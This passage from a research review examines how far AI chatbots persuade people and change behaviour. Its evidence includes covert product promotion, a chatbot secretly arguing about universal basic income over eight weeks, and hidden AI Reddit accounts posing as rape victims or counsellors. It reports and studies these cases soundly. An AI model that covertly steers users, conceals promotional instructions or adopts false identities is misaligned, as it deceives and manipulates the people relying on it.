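A trial of ordinary written messages had a similar result. Ostarek, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Messaging strategies to inspire public support for the right to protest*, gave about 3,500 British adults one of five short texts defending protest rights, or an unrelated text. All five made attitudes more favourable, and three made people more willing to act. Only one, which described what protests had achieved, raised the share who clicked through to a real petition or a tool for contacting their MP, by 2 percentage points. A different text, about companies using the courts against protesters, improved attitudes most. With about 600 people per group, the trial could easily have missed small increases in clicks from the other texts,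 so more than one may have had an effect. Still, willingness to act, like attitudes, was evidently not a reliable guide to clicking.

Polanco (2026), in *The Effects Of Digital Advocacy*, reports that videos and articles about farmed animals affected people emotionally but did not change their behaviour, and that some backfired among people who usually sympathise with the cause.

An AI chatbot that barely changes opinions could still get many people to sign a petition or raise turnout on one side, and an evaluation that records only attitudes would miss that danger. Such an evaluation could also overrate the danger from a chatbot that changes many opinions but leads to little action.

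### Other gaps between belief and action

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind looked for such gaps across several subjects in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with the model Gemini 3 Pro, which was secretly promoting one option. In one version, the model was told to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt, and in another it was told only to promote the option. The comparison group turned over cards with one-sided information. Afterwards, everyone could take two actions, one of which involved their own bonus money.

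| Subject | Beliefs, AI compared with cards | Action without money | Action with money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Changed more | Signing a petition: more | Donating: no clear difference |
| Finance | Changed more | Asking for a financial adviser: no clear difference | Investing the bonus: more |
| Health | Mixed, but more people switched sides when the AI used manipulative tactics | Asking for a health adviser: no clear difference | Paying for a trial supply: no clear difference |

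The cells marked "no clear difference" show that the AI's advantage over the cards in changing beliefs did not reliably carry over into action. The AI may still have influenced behaviour in these cases, because the cards were persuasive too. On policy, the advantage carried over to the free action, but in finance it carried over to the one that put money at stake.

The petition result could arise without anyone becoming more willing to sign. Participants saw a petition that matched the view they had just expressed, and the researchers counted signatures for the side the AI had argued for. Suppose 40 people in 100 favour a policy after reading the cards and 50 in 100 do after talking with the AI, and half of those in favour sign a petition supporting it. The cards then produce 20 signatures and the AI produces 25. The extra five come entirely from changed opinions. In this design, the petition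 depended on the participant's opinion, whereas the British participants all saw the same petition for their issue whatever they thought of it. The organisation asking for money was matched to participants' views in the same way, which makes the lack of a difference in donations more striking.

The charities, funds and supplements were all fictitious, but participants learned this only afterwards. This matters little for measuring a decision, provided people believed the story. The researchers stopped participants from leaving the browser window so they couldn't look the organisations up, which removed a check that people have in ordinary life.

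In one study of conspiracy theories, similar changes in belief came with very different behaviour. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. Both versions substantially changed average belief in the intended direction. Participants also wrote mock social media posts, and arguing against the theory had a large positive effect on these, while arguing for it had little effect. Perhaps people who half believe a conspiracy theory are reluctant to endorse it publicly. The posts never went online, so the study does not measure what people would share.

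### Buying what the chatbot recommends

In shopping, the behaviour is choosing a product, and people may have no prior opinion to change. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 American readers of e-books to pick a book from a catalogue of real titles. The software had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page and others used a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The last column below gives a detection score. Participants who noticed no steering scored zero, and the others scored the share of the books they named as promoted that actually were.

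| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books listed first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide the fact | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The sponsored books were selected at random, so they were no better than the others on average, and people choosing blindly would have picked one about 20% of the time. Moving from a search page to a chatbot made little difference by itself to the share of people who chose a sponsored book, but telling the chatbot to promote those books more than doubled it.

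Participants' own accounts would not have revealed this. Only 22.3% of those who used the openly promotional chatbot said they had noticed any bias. Participants were more satisfied with every version of the chatbot than with the search page, including the version that only listed sponsored books first and hardly affected choices. But they were no more confident that their book suited them, and no more likely to say they would read it. A company that monitored only customer satisfaction could therefore introduce the promotion without noticing its effect on choices.

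The chatbots' tactics may help explain why. They praised sponsored books, but customers chose a sponsored book most often when the chatbot added caveats about the other books or described them flatly. Customers steered this way may think less of the books they passed over without thinking more of the one they chose. The researchers did not assign the tactics at random, though, so the association could partly reflect differences among customers.

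Being aware of the promotion did not protect people much either. With labels and a warning, people identified promoted books far more often, but more than half still chose one. The labels may have helped somewhat. Salvi and colleagues estimated a fall of 5.7 percentage points, but it was not statistically significant, with an interval from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of 1. They also tested the labelled version on new participants about three weeks after the unlabelled one, so people were not randomly assigned to see labels.

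To see whether people valued their choice, the researchers let them swap the book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no clear difference between versions. After participants learned which books were sponsored, the share fell by about 5 points in each of the three promotional versions. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of genuine conviction. But about two-thirds of participants preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40. The choice mattered very little to most of them, and people may be easiest to steer when they don't much care.

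If participants were equally likely to keep sponsored and other books rather than swap them, at a rate of about 35%, then 21% of people who used the promotional chatbot kept a sponsored book, compared with 8% of those who used the search page. The ratio is unchanged, but the gap shrinks from 39 percentage points to 13 or 14. The researchers later found they couldn't supply the e-books and paid out the retail price instead. Participants learned this only after deciding, so it does not affect the result.

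### What an act inside a paid study leaves out

Signing a petition with a real name is better evidence of behaviour than a rating on a survey scale, but the experiment makes signing unusually easy because the petition appears on the same screen moments after the conversation. Outside a study, people have to come across the petition and choose to open it. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. Paying participants removes that difficulty, whether the experiment measures actions or attitudes.

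The money is also unusual, because people probably give away a bonus they received five minutes ago more readily than the same sum from next week's wages, and participants in the second petition experiment could not keep the £0.25 anyway. People might also sign out of politeness, particularly after spending several minutes with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them to. This is less likely than with a rating, because signing puts their real name on a public petition, but it is still possible.

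Part of the effect may come simply from being asked to sign. People in the control group talked about recycling or sweeteners and then saw a petition that nobody had mentioned, while those in the persuasion group had already discussed it. A one-line request to sign might have produced some of the 19.7 points, but neither experiment included a group that received only a request. The style of a request may matter less than whether one is made. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), chatbots with eight different personalities asked people to support a charity. The only aspect of personality that affected giving was whether the chatbot was optimistic or pessimistic, and that effect was small.

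The acts that worry people most take more effort or have to be repeated. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues name vaccination, dieting and news consumption as behaviours for future research. Voting should be studied too. People vote days or weeks after seeing most campaign messages, have seen many competing ones, and often already have firm views on the issue. None of the experiments described here tested whether a conversation with an AI changed who turned out or how they voted.

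Researchers can't safely extrapolate from a signature to these acts. The effect may shrink as the acts demand more of people, since fewer will be close to acting. But a chatbot that someone uses every day could remind them of an appointment or help them fill in a form, which a single conversation in a study can't do.

### When a stated attitude is enough

When a claim is about opinion, a stated attitude is the right outcome to measure, and a changed belief can matter even if nobody acts on it right away. Researchers can use a randomized experiment and a well-worded question to test whether a chatbot makes people more favourable to a tuition policy or more likely to believe a false rumour. The usual doubts still apply, since respondents may answer out of politeness and the effect may not last.

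Researchers need a record of what people did, or of something very close to it, to claim that AI can get people to vote, donate, buy or take a medicine. They need the same evidence to claim that one model or strategy is more dangerous than another because it produces more action. Attitude experiments can suggest which models or strategies to study, but the petition experiments give no reason to trust attitude change as a way to rank them by their effect on behaviour. Stated willingness to act is only a partial substitute for a record of behaviour, as the protest texts showed.

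Claims of safety also require a behavioural measure, because a model that hardly changes attitudes may still mobilize people who already agree with it, or steer customers who have no opinion. For covert steering, researchers need to record both what people chose and whether they noticed the steering, because most people who were steered in the bookshop had no complaint to report.

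## How persuasive is AI in ordinary use?

In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or sinus treatments. Velez and colleagues cite the episode as an example of a common fear that a company could influence the opinions of millions of users by changing its chatbot's instructions. Grok's digressions were obvious, but a subtler attempt might go unnoticed. Survey experiments can't show how well such an attempt would work, because researchers pay participants to discuss the topic being studied. Velez and colleagues therefore built their own chatbot, recruited thousands of people to use it for everyday purposes and then changed its instructions for some of them.

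### A chatbot with a hidden aim

In the summer of 2026 the researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 people enrolled. The chatbot had most features of commercial chatbots, including web search, file uploads and a voice mode. People who used another AI system could import a summary of their preferences. During a four-week warm-up, the researchers paid all participants to complete tasks such as planning a trip or checking a political claim, and participants' average trust in the chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

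On 4 August the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 active participants to three groups:

| Group | People | Eight weeks of ordinary use | Conversation in the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 1,106 | Ordinary chatbot | Autumn |
| Stealth | 1,422 | Chatbot that covertly argued about a universal basic income | Autumn |
| Overt | 632 | Ordinary chatbot | Openly persuasive, about a universal basic income |

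A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular payment from the government to everyone, whether or not they work. The researchers chose it because few Americans have firm opinions about it and because it fits easily into conversations about jobs and money. It is also a policy that AI companies might want to promote, since some people in the industry see it as an answer to unemployment caused by AI.

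The stealth chatbot argued against whatever position the participant had reported beforehand. For participants with no preference, it argued a randomly chosen side. It was instructed to mention UBI briefly, at most once per conversation, and only when the topic fit naturally. A second AI model checked these mentions and removed closing paragraphs that seemed forced.

### Eight weeks against one conversation

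In the final survey, everyone answered three questions about UBI, had a short conversation and then answered the same questions again. The researchers estimated the stealth effect from the first set of answers by comparing the stealth group with the other two groups combined, since neither had yet used a chatbot with instructions about UBI. They estimated the overt effect from the second set by comparing the overt and control groups.

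| Measure | Stealth, eight weeks | Overt, one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Three questions combined (SD) | 0.034 (interval about 0 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| The same, on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Yes-or-no vote on $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The evidence that stealth persuasion had any effect is weak. The researchers had registered a one-sided test, a test only for movement towards the chatbot's side, and the 0.034 SD is statistically significant on it (*p* = 0.025), but the usual two-sided confidence interval just touches zero. The result on the yes-or-no item could easily be due to chance. Seven weekly surveys, each with one of the three UBI questions, showed no detectable effect in any week and no sign of one building up.

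The evidence against a large effect is much stronger. The top of the interval, 0.069 SD, is less than a fifth of the overt effect. About 81% of each group completed the final survey, so uneven dropout can't explain the result. The overt conversation substantially shifted the views of people from the same pool, so the stealth chatbot's failure can't be due to participants being impossible to persuade.

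Velez and colleagues compare the stealth effect to the effect of campaign advertisements on candidates' popularity, and point out that even an effect this small could matter in a close election. If a million users voted on such a proposal, 1 percentage point would be 10,000 votes, but the interval runs from a loss of 16,000 votes to a gain of 37,000.

### How rarely the subject came up

The researchers had expected almost everyone in the stealth group to encounter UBI, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economic news story to a daily digest that participants already received, and put suggestions for conversations about money and the economy on the home page. All three groups got both features, so the comparison between them remained fair. By the end, 60% of the stealth group had encountered the topic. At the earlier pace, reaching that many people would have taken another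 11 weeks.

Even with this help, the chatbot raised UBI in only about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations. It mentioned UBI more often when assigned to argue for it (an average of 3.0 conversations per person) than when assigned to argue against it (1.8). The arguments against were often weaker too, because the chatbot tended to acknowledge the policy's benefits before expressing doubt. This may be why the stealth effect was larger among opponents of UBI (0.057 SD) than among supporters (0.022 SD), whereas the overt conversation moved supporters more. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and the stealth estimates are too imprecise to support a firm conclusion about the difference.

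The chatbot would have had fewer natural opportunities to discuss most political subjects. Everyday questions about money and work made up 4.5% of conversations on the platform, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion. People in the stealth group averaged about 65 conversations each during the experiment. At that rate, 100 users would have only two or three conversations about abortion in eight weeks.

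The estimated effect is still only 0.068 SD among people who received an argument because of their assignment, so a scarcity of openings can't fully explain why the effect is small. Participants whose earlier conversations suggested they would offer more openings heard more arguments but were no more persuaded.

### When people do discuss the topic

The social-media test, run during the warm-up with all 4,423 enrolled participants, shows that a hidden instruction can change opinions if people spend time on the subject. The one-sided chatbot left out social media's harms to mental health and steered web searches towards favourable evidence. Neither it nor the balanced chatbot revealed its instructions.

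The later surveys make this one of the more detailed records of how such an effect fades. The effect fell from 0.17 SD at first to 0.10 SD three weeks later, stayed between 0.06 and 0.08 SD for some weeks after that, and was 0.03 SD in the final survey, indistinguishable from zero. The effect on one belief lasted longer than the rest, as participants who had used the one-sided version were still less likely, eight weeks after the first measurement, to agree that scientists consider social media harmful.

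The chatbot mostly changed beliefs about harm. Agreement that heavy social media use damages young people's mental health fell by 0.18 SD. Support for banning children under 16 from social media fell by only about 0.05 SD, a drop that could be due to chance. People may have other reasons to support a ban, such as bullying or lost sleep. The researchers did not register this test in advance, and between a third and a half of the participants were missing from each survey, at similar rates in the two groups.

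### What users noticed

In the final survey, the researchers asked participants about the chatbot to check whether the stealth group had noticed anything. Stealth participants were slightly more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them (0.13 SD) and that it felt biased (0.12 SD). They were also less willing to recommend it to a friend or keep using it (both 0.11 SD lower). These averages include the 40% of people who never encountered the topic. If those people noticed nothing unusual, the rise in suspicion of persuasion among the rest was 0.13 ÷ 0.6, or roughly 0.2 SD.

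Trust in the chatbot did not measurably fall; the estimate was a rise of 0.03 SD (interval −0.04 to 0.09). The stealth group also sent about as many messages as the other groups, but this is little evidence of whether dissatisfied users would leave, because everyone earned $4 for each week they held at least ten conversations. The result for willingness to continue is also fragile. The researchers added these questions late in the study and treat them as exploratory, and the differences are barely statistically significant after adjusting for the number of questions asked.

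A company could make its chatbot argue more forcefully, but users might like it less. The researchers took the opening messages of 437 stealth conversations and generated new replies using the openly persuasive instruction. They then scored the original and new replies with a *reward model*, software trained to predict which answers people prefer. The stealth reply scored higher in 67% of pairs, and in 80% of the pairs where the overt reply mentioned UBI. This is only indirect evidence, because no real user saw the overt replies, but it fits the finding that even restrained persuasion made people like the chatbot less.

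### Would the effect be larger outside the experiment?

Several features of the experiment probably made persuasion easier than usual. Participants were paid to use the chatbot often, and the researchers altered the platform to create more opportunities for persuasion. People's views on UBI are also easy to change. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on more polarizing issues or in a prominent election campaign.

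Other features of the study probably made persuasion harder. The consent form told participants that they might encounter persuasive information, which could have made them wary. In the experiments by Orchinik and Rand, short warnings about AI cut persuasion by about half. The researchers also changed only the chatbot's written instructions, whereas a developer could train a model to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues raised the effect of a small open model by about half by training it this way, though commercial models gained much less.

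As a rough estimate, if the consent form halved the stealth effect and training would have increased it by half, the effect without the warning and with the training would be 0.034 × 2 × 1.5 = 0.10 SD, or 0.21 SD at the top of the confidence interval. The 0.10 SD estimate is still less than a third of the overt effect, which participants showed despite having read the same consent form.

The instruction's restraint is harder to adjust for. A company that cared less about being caught could have its chatbot mention a policy several times a week, or favour one party on every subject. The experiment did not test this, and nobody can estimate the effect by scaling up the 0.034. More frequent mentions might persuade more people, or they might irritate them, as Grok's did. Four weeks is also a short time to get to know a chatbot. The effect was larger among people who trusted the platform beforehand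 (0.060 SD) than among those who did not (0.021 SD), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Fewer than one in a thousand of the people invited took part in the experiment. About three-quarters of the participants lived in California, and as a group they were more Democratic and more likely to have voted in 2024 than registered voters across the three states. The results may not carry over to countries where people use chatbots differently or have fewer other sources of news. The researchers cancelled a planned follow-up survey because the stealth effect was so small, so it is unclear how long the stealth and overt effects lasted.

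### Does familiarity make people more receptive?

People who have used the same chatbot for a year may be more open to its suggestions than participants who use one for the first time in a survey. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) studied the early stages of repeated use in *Tailored to you*. They paid people to talk with a chatbot about personal relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days, and analysed data from the 992 who finished. One randomly chosen group used a chatbot that remembered earlier sessions, another used one that was given their answers to a long questionnaire, and a third used one with no personal information.

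In all three groups, participants felt closer to the chatbot as the week went on, rated it more competent and useful, and said they were more inclined to follow its advice. Personalization did little to speed this up, and after the first session both personalized groups were less inclined to take the advice. The researchers suggest that people might find it intrusive when a chatbot seems to know them already. That can't explain the result in the memory group, because its chatbot had nothing to remember yet. The cause there was perhaps the chatbot's instructions to personalize its replies.

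Akbulut and colleagues attribute the changes over the week to repeated exposure. This conclusion is less secure than the finding about personalization, because every group used a chatbot every day. The changes could also have come from the daily change of topic, from people growing used to the rating scales, or from dropout, since about 10% of participants had left by the end. If those who left disliked the chatbot, the rest would not represent everyone who began.

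The study measured how willing people said they were to take personal advice, not whether they adopted a chatbot's political opinions. It supports the idea that people warm to a chatbot with use. Trust in the chatbot also rose during the first month of the UBI experiment, but the weekly surveys showed no growth in persuasion over the eight weeks that followed.

### Hidden AI accounts on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who had not agreed to take part in a study at all. On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who finds a reply convincing awards it a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers used AI-run accounts to reply to 1,061 posts. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), their summary of the results, reports how often each version won a delta:

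| Author of the comment | Comments that won a delta |
|---|---|
| AI with personal details inferred from the poster's history | 18% |
| AI with only the text of the post | 17% |
| AI trained on comments that had won deltas in the past | 9% |
| Human users of the forum | 3% |

The experiment can't support the summary's claim that this surpasses all known benchmarks of human persuasiveness. The researchers randomly assigned posts to one of the three AI versions, so those versions can be compared fairly, but they did not assign human comments. People on the forum choose which posts to answer and how much effort to make, and their 3% figure presumably includes many quick remarks, whereas the AI wrote 16 drafts for each post and submitted the one that another model judged best.

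The researchers also discarded every post whose author later deleted it, which left 478 of the original 1,061. Posters who disliked the replies may have been more likely to delete their posts, which would make the remaining posters unusually receptive. The news site The Decoder reports a total of 1,783 AI comments and 137 deltas, or about 8% of comments. This is roughly half the rate of the two best versions, though the total may include follow-up replies and comments on posts that the researchers left out.

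Even a fair comparison with human commenters would not show how many minds the AI changed, because every post in the experiment received an AI comment. Suppose 30 posters in 100 would award a delta without AI comments, and 33 would with them. The AI's comments might receive 17 of those 33 deltas, but only three more posters would have changed their minds. The other 14 would have awarded a delta to a human if the AI had not commented. To measure the effect, the researchers would have had to leave some randomly chosen posts without AI comments and compare how often posters in the two groups awarded a delta to anyone.

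Deltas are also self-reports. Posters decide whether a comment changed their view, and people often judge this badly. Some deltas mark quite small changes. In one example exchange in the summary, the poster awards a delta and thanks the commenter for pointing out factors the poster had ignored, but doesn't report a change of position. The posters had also asked strangers to argue with them, on a forum that exists for that purpose. Although the setting is natural, the results may generalize poorly to people who use a chatbot for tasks such as planning dinner.

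The accounts also used false identities. According to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*, one posed as a male rape victim, another as a domestic violence counsellor and a third as a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. This makes the results harder to interpret. Readers may be persuaded by a supposed counsellor's claimed experience, and the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of the AI's writing.

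The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment only after it ended, and the moderators publicly denounced it as unauthorized. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its decision to approve the study but gave the lead researcher a warning. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the university said the results would not be published as the criticism grew. Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical". Without a full paper, other researchers can't easily check the analysis or find out what happened on the posts that were dropped.

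### AI-written messages from campaigns

Political campaigns have begun to use AI to contact voters directly. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes chatbots that text voters, record what they care about and sometimes try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat in West Virginia, used one even though he calls himself "personally pretty against AI". Republican strategists were planning AI phone calls for the same purpose, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026).

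Companies that sell AI political texting services tend to quote response rates. In WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, a partner at one firm says about 5–10% of people reply and that a few have talked to the chatbot for hours. A reply shows that a voter engaged with the message, but not that they changed their mind.

Still, the reply rate limits how much the texts can achieve through conversation. If everyone who replied moved by 21 percentage points, as people did in the overt conversation about UBI, the average effect across everyone the campaign texted would be between 1 and 2 points. This assumption is generous, because voters have firmer opinions about well-known candidates than about UBI, and most people who reply to a text won't have a long conversation.

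Campaigns are well placed to run a proper test because they start with a list of phone numbers and can leave some out at random. Public records show who voted, so a campaign could measure the effect on turnout without a survey, but measuring the effect on vote choice requires a large one. A simple comparison would need answers from about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 1 percentage point in an evenly divided electorate. The survey would need to include people who never replied to the text, because those who replied may have been more interested in the campaign from the start.

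Some existing survey experiments are relevant to this question but don't answer it. Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave people access to a chatbot that provided voting information and found no clear effect on whether they said they had voted or which way. That chatbot was built to inform people, so one built to persuade them might have a different effect. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the US and UK to imagine that a human campaigner or an AI chatbot had contacted them on behalf of a campaign they disagreed with. Participants read a description of the contact but no arguments, so the study could measure how they felt about being approached by a machine, but not whether it would persuade them.

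### Why election results can't settle it

AI-generated advertisements were much more visible than texts in the 2026 midterms. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reports that the spending was more than 3,000 times that of the 2024 elections and that 90% of the advertisements came from groups affiliated with the Republicans. The Republicans did badly, and James Talarico, the Texas Democrat whom AI advertisements had repeatedly mocked, won his Senate race. After the party's losses, Javaid (2026) spoke to Republican strategists for an NPR report headlined *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*.

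Judging whether the advertisements failed requires knowing how the same candidates would have done without them, which nobody observed. Simply comparing candidates who used them with candidates who didn't can get even the direction of the effect wrong. Suppose AI advertisements raise a party's vote by 1 percentage point wherever it uses them. The party runs them in ten districts where it would otherwise have won 46% of the vote, but not in ten safer districts where it wins 52%. With 47% of the vote in the first ten, it loses every district where it ran the advertisements and wins every district where it didn't, even though the advertisements increased its vote.

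Something like this may have happened in 2026. Parties spend most on attacking opponents who might win, so Talarico may have been the target of so many deepfakes because he was a strong candidate. AI advertising was also closely linked to the Republicans, so anything that hurt them across the country would have made the advertisements look ineffective. In May, before campaigns had spent most of the money, The Express Tribune (2026) reported that the Democrats seemed well placed to win the House of Representatives.

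Election results also reflect the other side's response. *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire* (Shuham, 2026) describes an advertisement in which Talarico walks among television sets showing the AI attacks on him and rebuts them. Another of his advertisements carried the words "Made by humans, not AI". If the attacks persuaded some voters and the replies won them back, the election result would be the same as if neither side had advertised, even though the attacks had worked.

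Strategists can't observe how the vote would have gone without the advertisements any better than anyone else can. When *The Express Tribune* reported on the advertisements in May, strategists and experts said they appeared to be effective. After the losses, the verdict was the opposite, though the only new evidence was the results. People who work in politics are also poor at predicting which messages persuade, and they may have a professional interest in how a defeat is explained.

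The same reasoning would make AI look powerful in other races. Wisconsin Public Radio reports that an AI assistant texted voters thought to be undecided before the state's Supreme Court election, to help the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. Taylor won, but her victory doesn't prove that the texts worked, just as Talarico's victory doesn't prove that the advertisements failed.

Claims that AI advertisements failed are also ambiguous. Without AI, the campaigns would probably have spent much of the money on conventional attack advertisements. If those would have done equally badly, the problem was the message, or advertising in general, and AI made no difference. A campaign could find out by randomly assigning areas to get an AI-generated advertisement, a conventional one with the same message, or neither. Comparing the first two groups would show what AI added, and comparing either with the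 third would show whether the advertising worked.

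## Why do the methods disagree, and can their results be combined?

Persuasion researchers encountered this kind of disagreement long before chatbots existed. In *Reconciling Conflicting Results Derived from Experimental and Survey Studies of Attitude Change* (1959), the psychologist Carl Hovland described experiments in which a third to a half of the audience changed their opinions. Surveys of real audiences found much less change. In a study of the 1940 US presidential election, Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues estimated that the campaign had changed the political position of only about 5% of the voters they followed.

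Hovland thought both sets of results could be right, because the studies differed in much more than method. Experimenters had a captive audience, often students in a classroom, who may have assumed that their teacher endorsed the message. People at home choose what to read and hear, and mostly choose things they already agree with. Experimenters also measured opinions soon after the message and chose topics on which opinions change easily, whereas the surveys asked about matters such as party choice, on which people have long-standing commitments. People who see or hear a message at home can also discuss it with friends, who may argue them out of it.

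The surveys covered a whole campaign with all its repetition, while experimenters usually tested a single message, so the surveys should have found larger effects. The eight-week experiment on universal basic income (UBI) is puzzling for the same reason, since weeks of arguments from a chatbot had less effect than one conversation.

### The same news in two settings

Barabas and Jerit (2010), in *Are Survey Experiments Externally Valid?*, compared three national survey experiments on immigration and Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, with two real government announcements on the same topics. Giving people the information in a survey increased their knowledge and changed their attitudes. The announcements had no discernible effect on the public as a whole. They did affect people who had encountered the same facts in the news, but these effects were smaller than in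 the survey experiments and sometimes went in the opposite direction. Lack of exposure therefore seems to explain only part of the gap, although people who follow the news may differ from those who don't.

Jerit, Barabas and Clifford (2013), in *Comparing Contemporaneous Laboratory and Field Experiments on Media Effects*, made a tighter comparison. They randomly assigned 12,000 registered voters in Tallahassee, Florida, half to a field experiment and half to a laboratory experiment. In the field experiment, half the households received a free Sunday subscription to the local newspaper, with a flyer saying they had won it in a draw. After two issues had arrived, everyone in the field experiment was mailed a questionnaire. The laboratory group were invited to sessions held that same week in a university computer room, with $30 for attending. A random half of those who came read four prominent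 political stories from the same two issues before answering the same questions.

Effects were significantly larger in the laboratory, especially on opinions that were obviously connected with the stories. Jerit and colleagues suggest that this is because laboratory participants could hardly avoid the stories, knew they were being studied, and answered within minutes. The data give some support to the third explanation, because the gap narrowed when the time between reading and answering was more similar in the two settings. The researchers compared people by assigned group, so the field effect also includes households that threw the newspaper away. People willing to travel to a campus for $30 may also differ from those willing to post back a questionnaire, even though both groups came from the same list.

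### Campaigns, advertisements and the choice of subject

Campaign research gives the lowest benchmark. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments on canvassing, phone calls, mail and advertising. Their best estimate of the average effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections was zero. They found immediate effects when campaigns contacted voters long before election day, but these faded before the vote.

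*Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025), an essay on AI and elections, cites two large tests of online advertising with similar results. An eight-month campaign aimed at 2 million persuadable voters had small but detectable effects on who turned out. In the other test, researchers removed political advertisements from some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 US election and found no effect on turnout, knowledge or opinions of the candidates. The removed advertisements came from both sides and their effects could have cancelled out, so the second result doesn't show that each advertisement was useless.

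Survey experiments, like field experiments, can find small effects. In *The small effects of political advertising are small* (2020), Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck showed people advertisements from the 2016 US presidential campaign in 59 survey experiments and asked for their opinions straight afterwards. On average, an advertisement moved ratings of the candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale and vote choice by about 0.7 percentage points.

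A short video advocating in-state tuition for undocumented immigrants raised support by 13.5 points when Chen and colleagues tested it against newer chatbots. In both cases the researchers guaranteed exposure and measured the effect immediately, yet one effect was about 19 times the other. The samples and videos differed, but much of the difference probably comes from the subject. By late 2016 nearly every American had an opinion of Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton, while few had thought much about tuition rules. Comparing an AI experiment on an obscure policy with a field experiment on a presidential race therefore mixes the effects of setting and subject, as Hovland warned.

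### Where the tenfold gap comes from

The UBI experiment avoids this problem because it measured the stealth and overt effects in the same pool of people, using the same policy and questions. The overt conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations (SD) and the stealth chatbot by 0.034 SD, so the overt effect was 10.6 times as large. Part of the gap arose because many people in the stealth group never heard an argument.

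Assignment raised the share of people who received at least one argument for the chatbot's side by only 51 percentage points. Velez and colleagues divide the effect of assignment by that increase to get a complier effect of 0.068 SD, about twice the effect of assignment. The overt effect is still 0.36 ÷ 0.068 = 5.3 times as large. Exposure therefore accounts for roughly a factor of two in the tenfold gap, and something about the arguments people received accounts for the remaining factor of roughly five.

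This breakdown assumes that the stealth instruction had no influence on people who never received a counted argument. This may not hold, because the count includes only conversations in which the chatbot argued its assigned side, and a neutral mention of UBI might also have had some effect. Counting everyone who encountered the subject, about 60% of the group, could lower the estimate to as little as 0.057 SD. The breakdown also assumes that being in the stealth group caused nobody to miss an argument they would otherwise have received. This assumption, called monotonicity, is safe here because only about 1% of people in the other groups received such an argument.

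To compare 0.068 with 0.36, we must also assume that the people the stealth chatbot reached would have responded to an overt conversation about as much as everyone else did. They had talked to a chatbot about jobs and money, and their views on UBI may have been firmer or weaker than other people's. The estimate of the complier effect is also imprecise, with an interval from zero to 0.136 SD, so the remaining factor could be as low as 2.6 or much higher than five.

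Spreading the stealth arguments over eight weeks, in answers to questions about something else, may have weakened them more than their short length did. In the median stealth conversation, the sentences that mentioned UBI added up to 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt conversation. But people who received any argument had about 2.7 such conversations each, so they read roughly 150 words in total, not far short of the overt figure. In the overt chat, participants also had to respond to the argument, and the chatbot could answer their objections.

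The effect of the arguments may also have faded by the time of the final survey. Velez and colleagues found a complier effect of 0.14 SD, about twice the overall figure, among the 24% of respondents who, in the 24 hours before that survey, had held a conversation with an opening to bring up UBI. If fading explained this difference, it would account for a factor of about 2 in the fivefold gap, and a weaker message would account for the remaining factor of 2.6.

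That split is doubtful, however. The chatbot mentioned UBI in only about 11% of the conversations that offered an opening, so most of these people had probably not heard an argument in the last day. Recent arguments could explain the whole difference only if each had about as large an effect as an overt conversation. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the data, and people who talked about money just before the survey may differ from the rest. Chance could also explain much of the difference.

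Politeness after the overt conversation may instead explain part of the fivefold difference. If politeness accounted for a quarter of the measured 0.36 SD, the true overt effect would be 0.27 SD and the remaining difference would be about fourfold.

### Did more arguments persuade more people?

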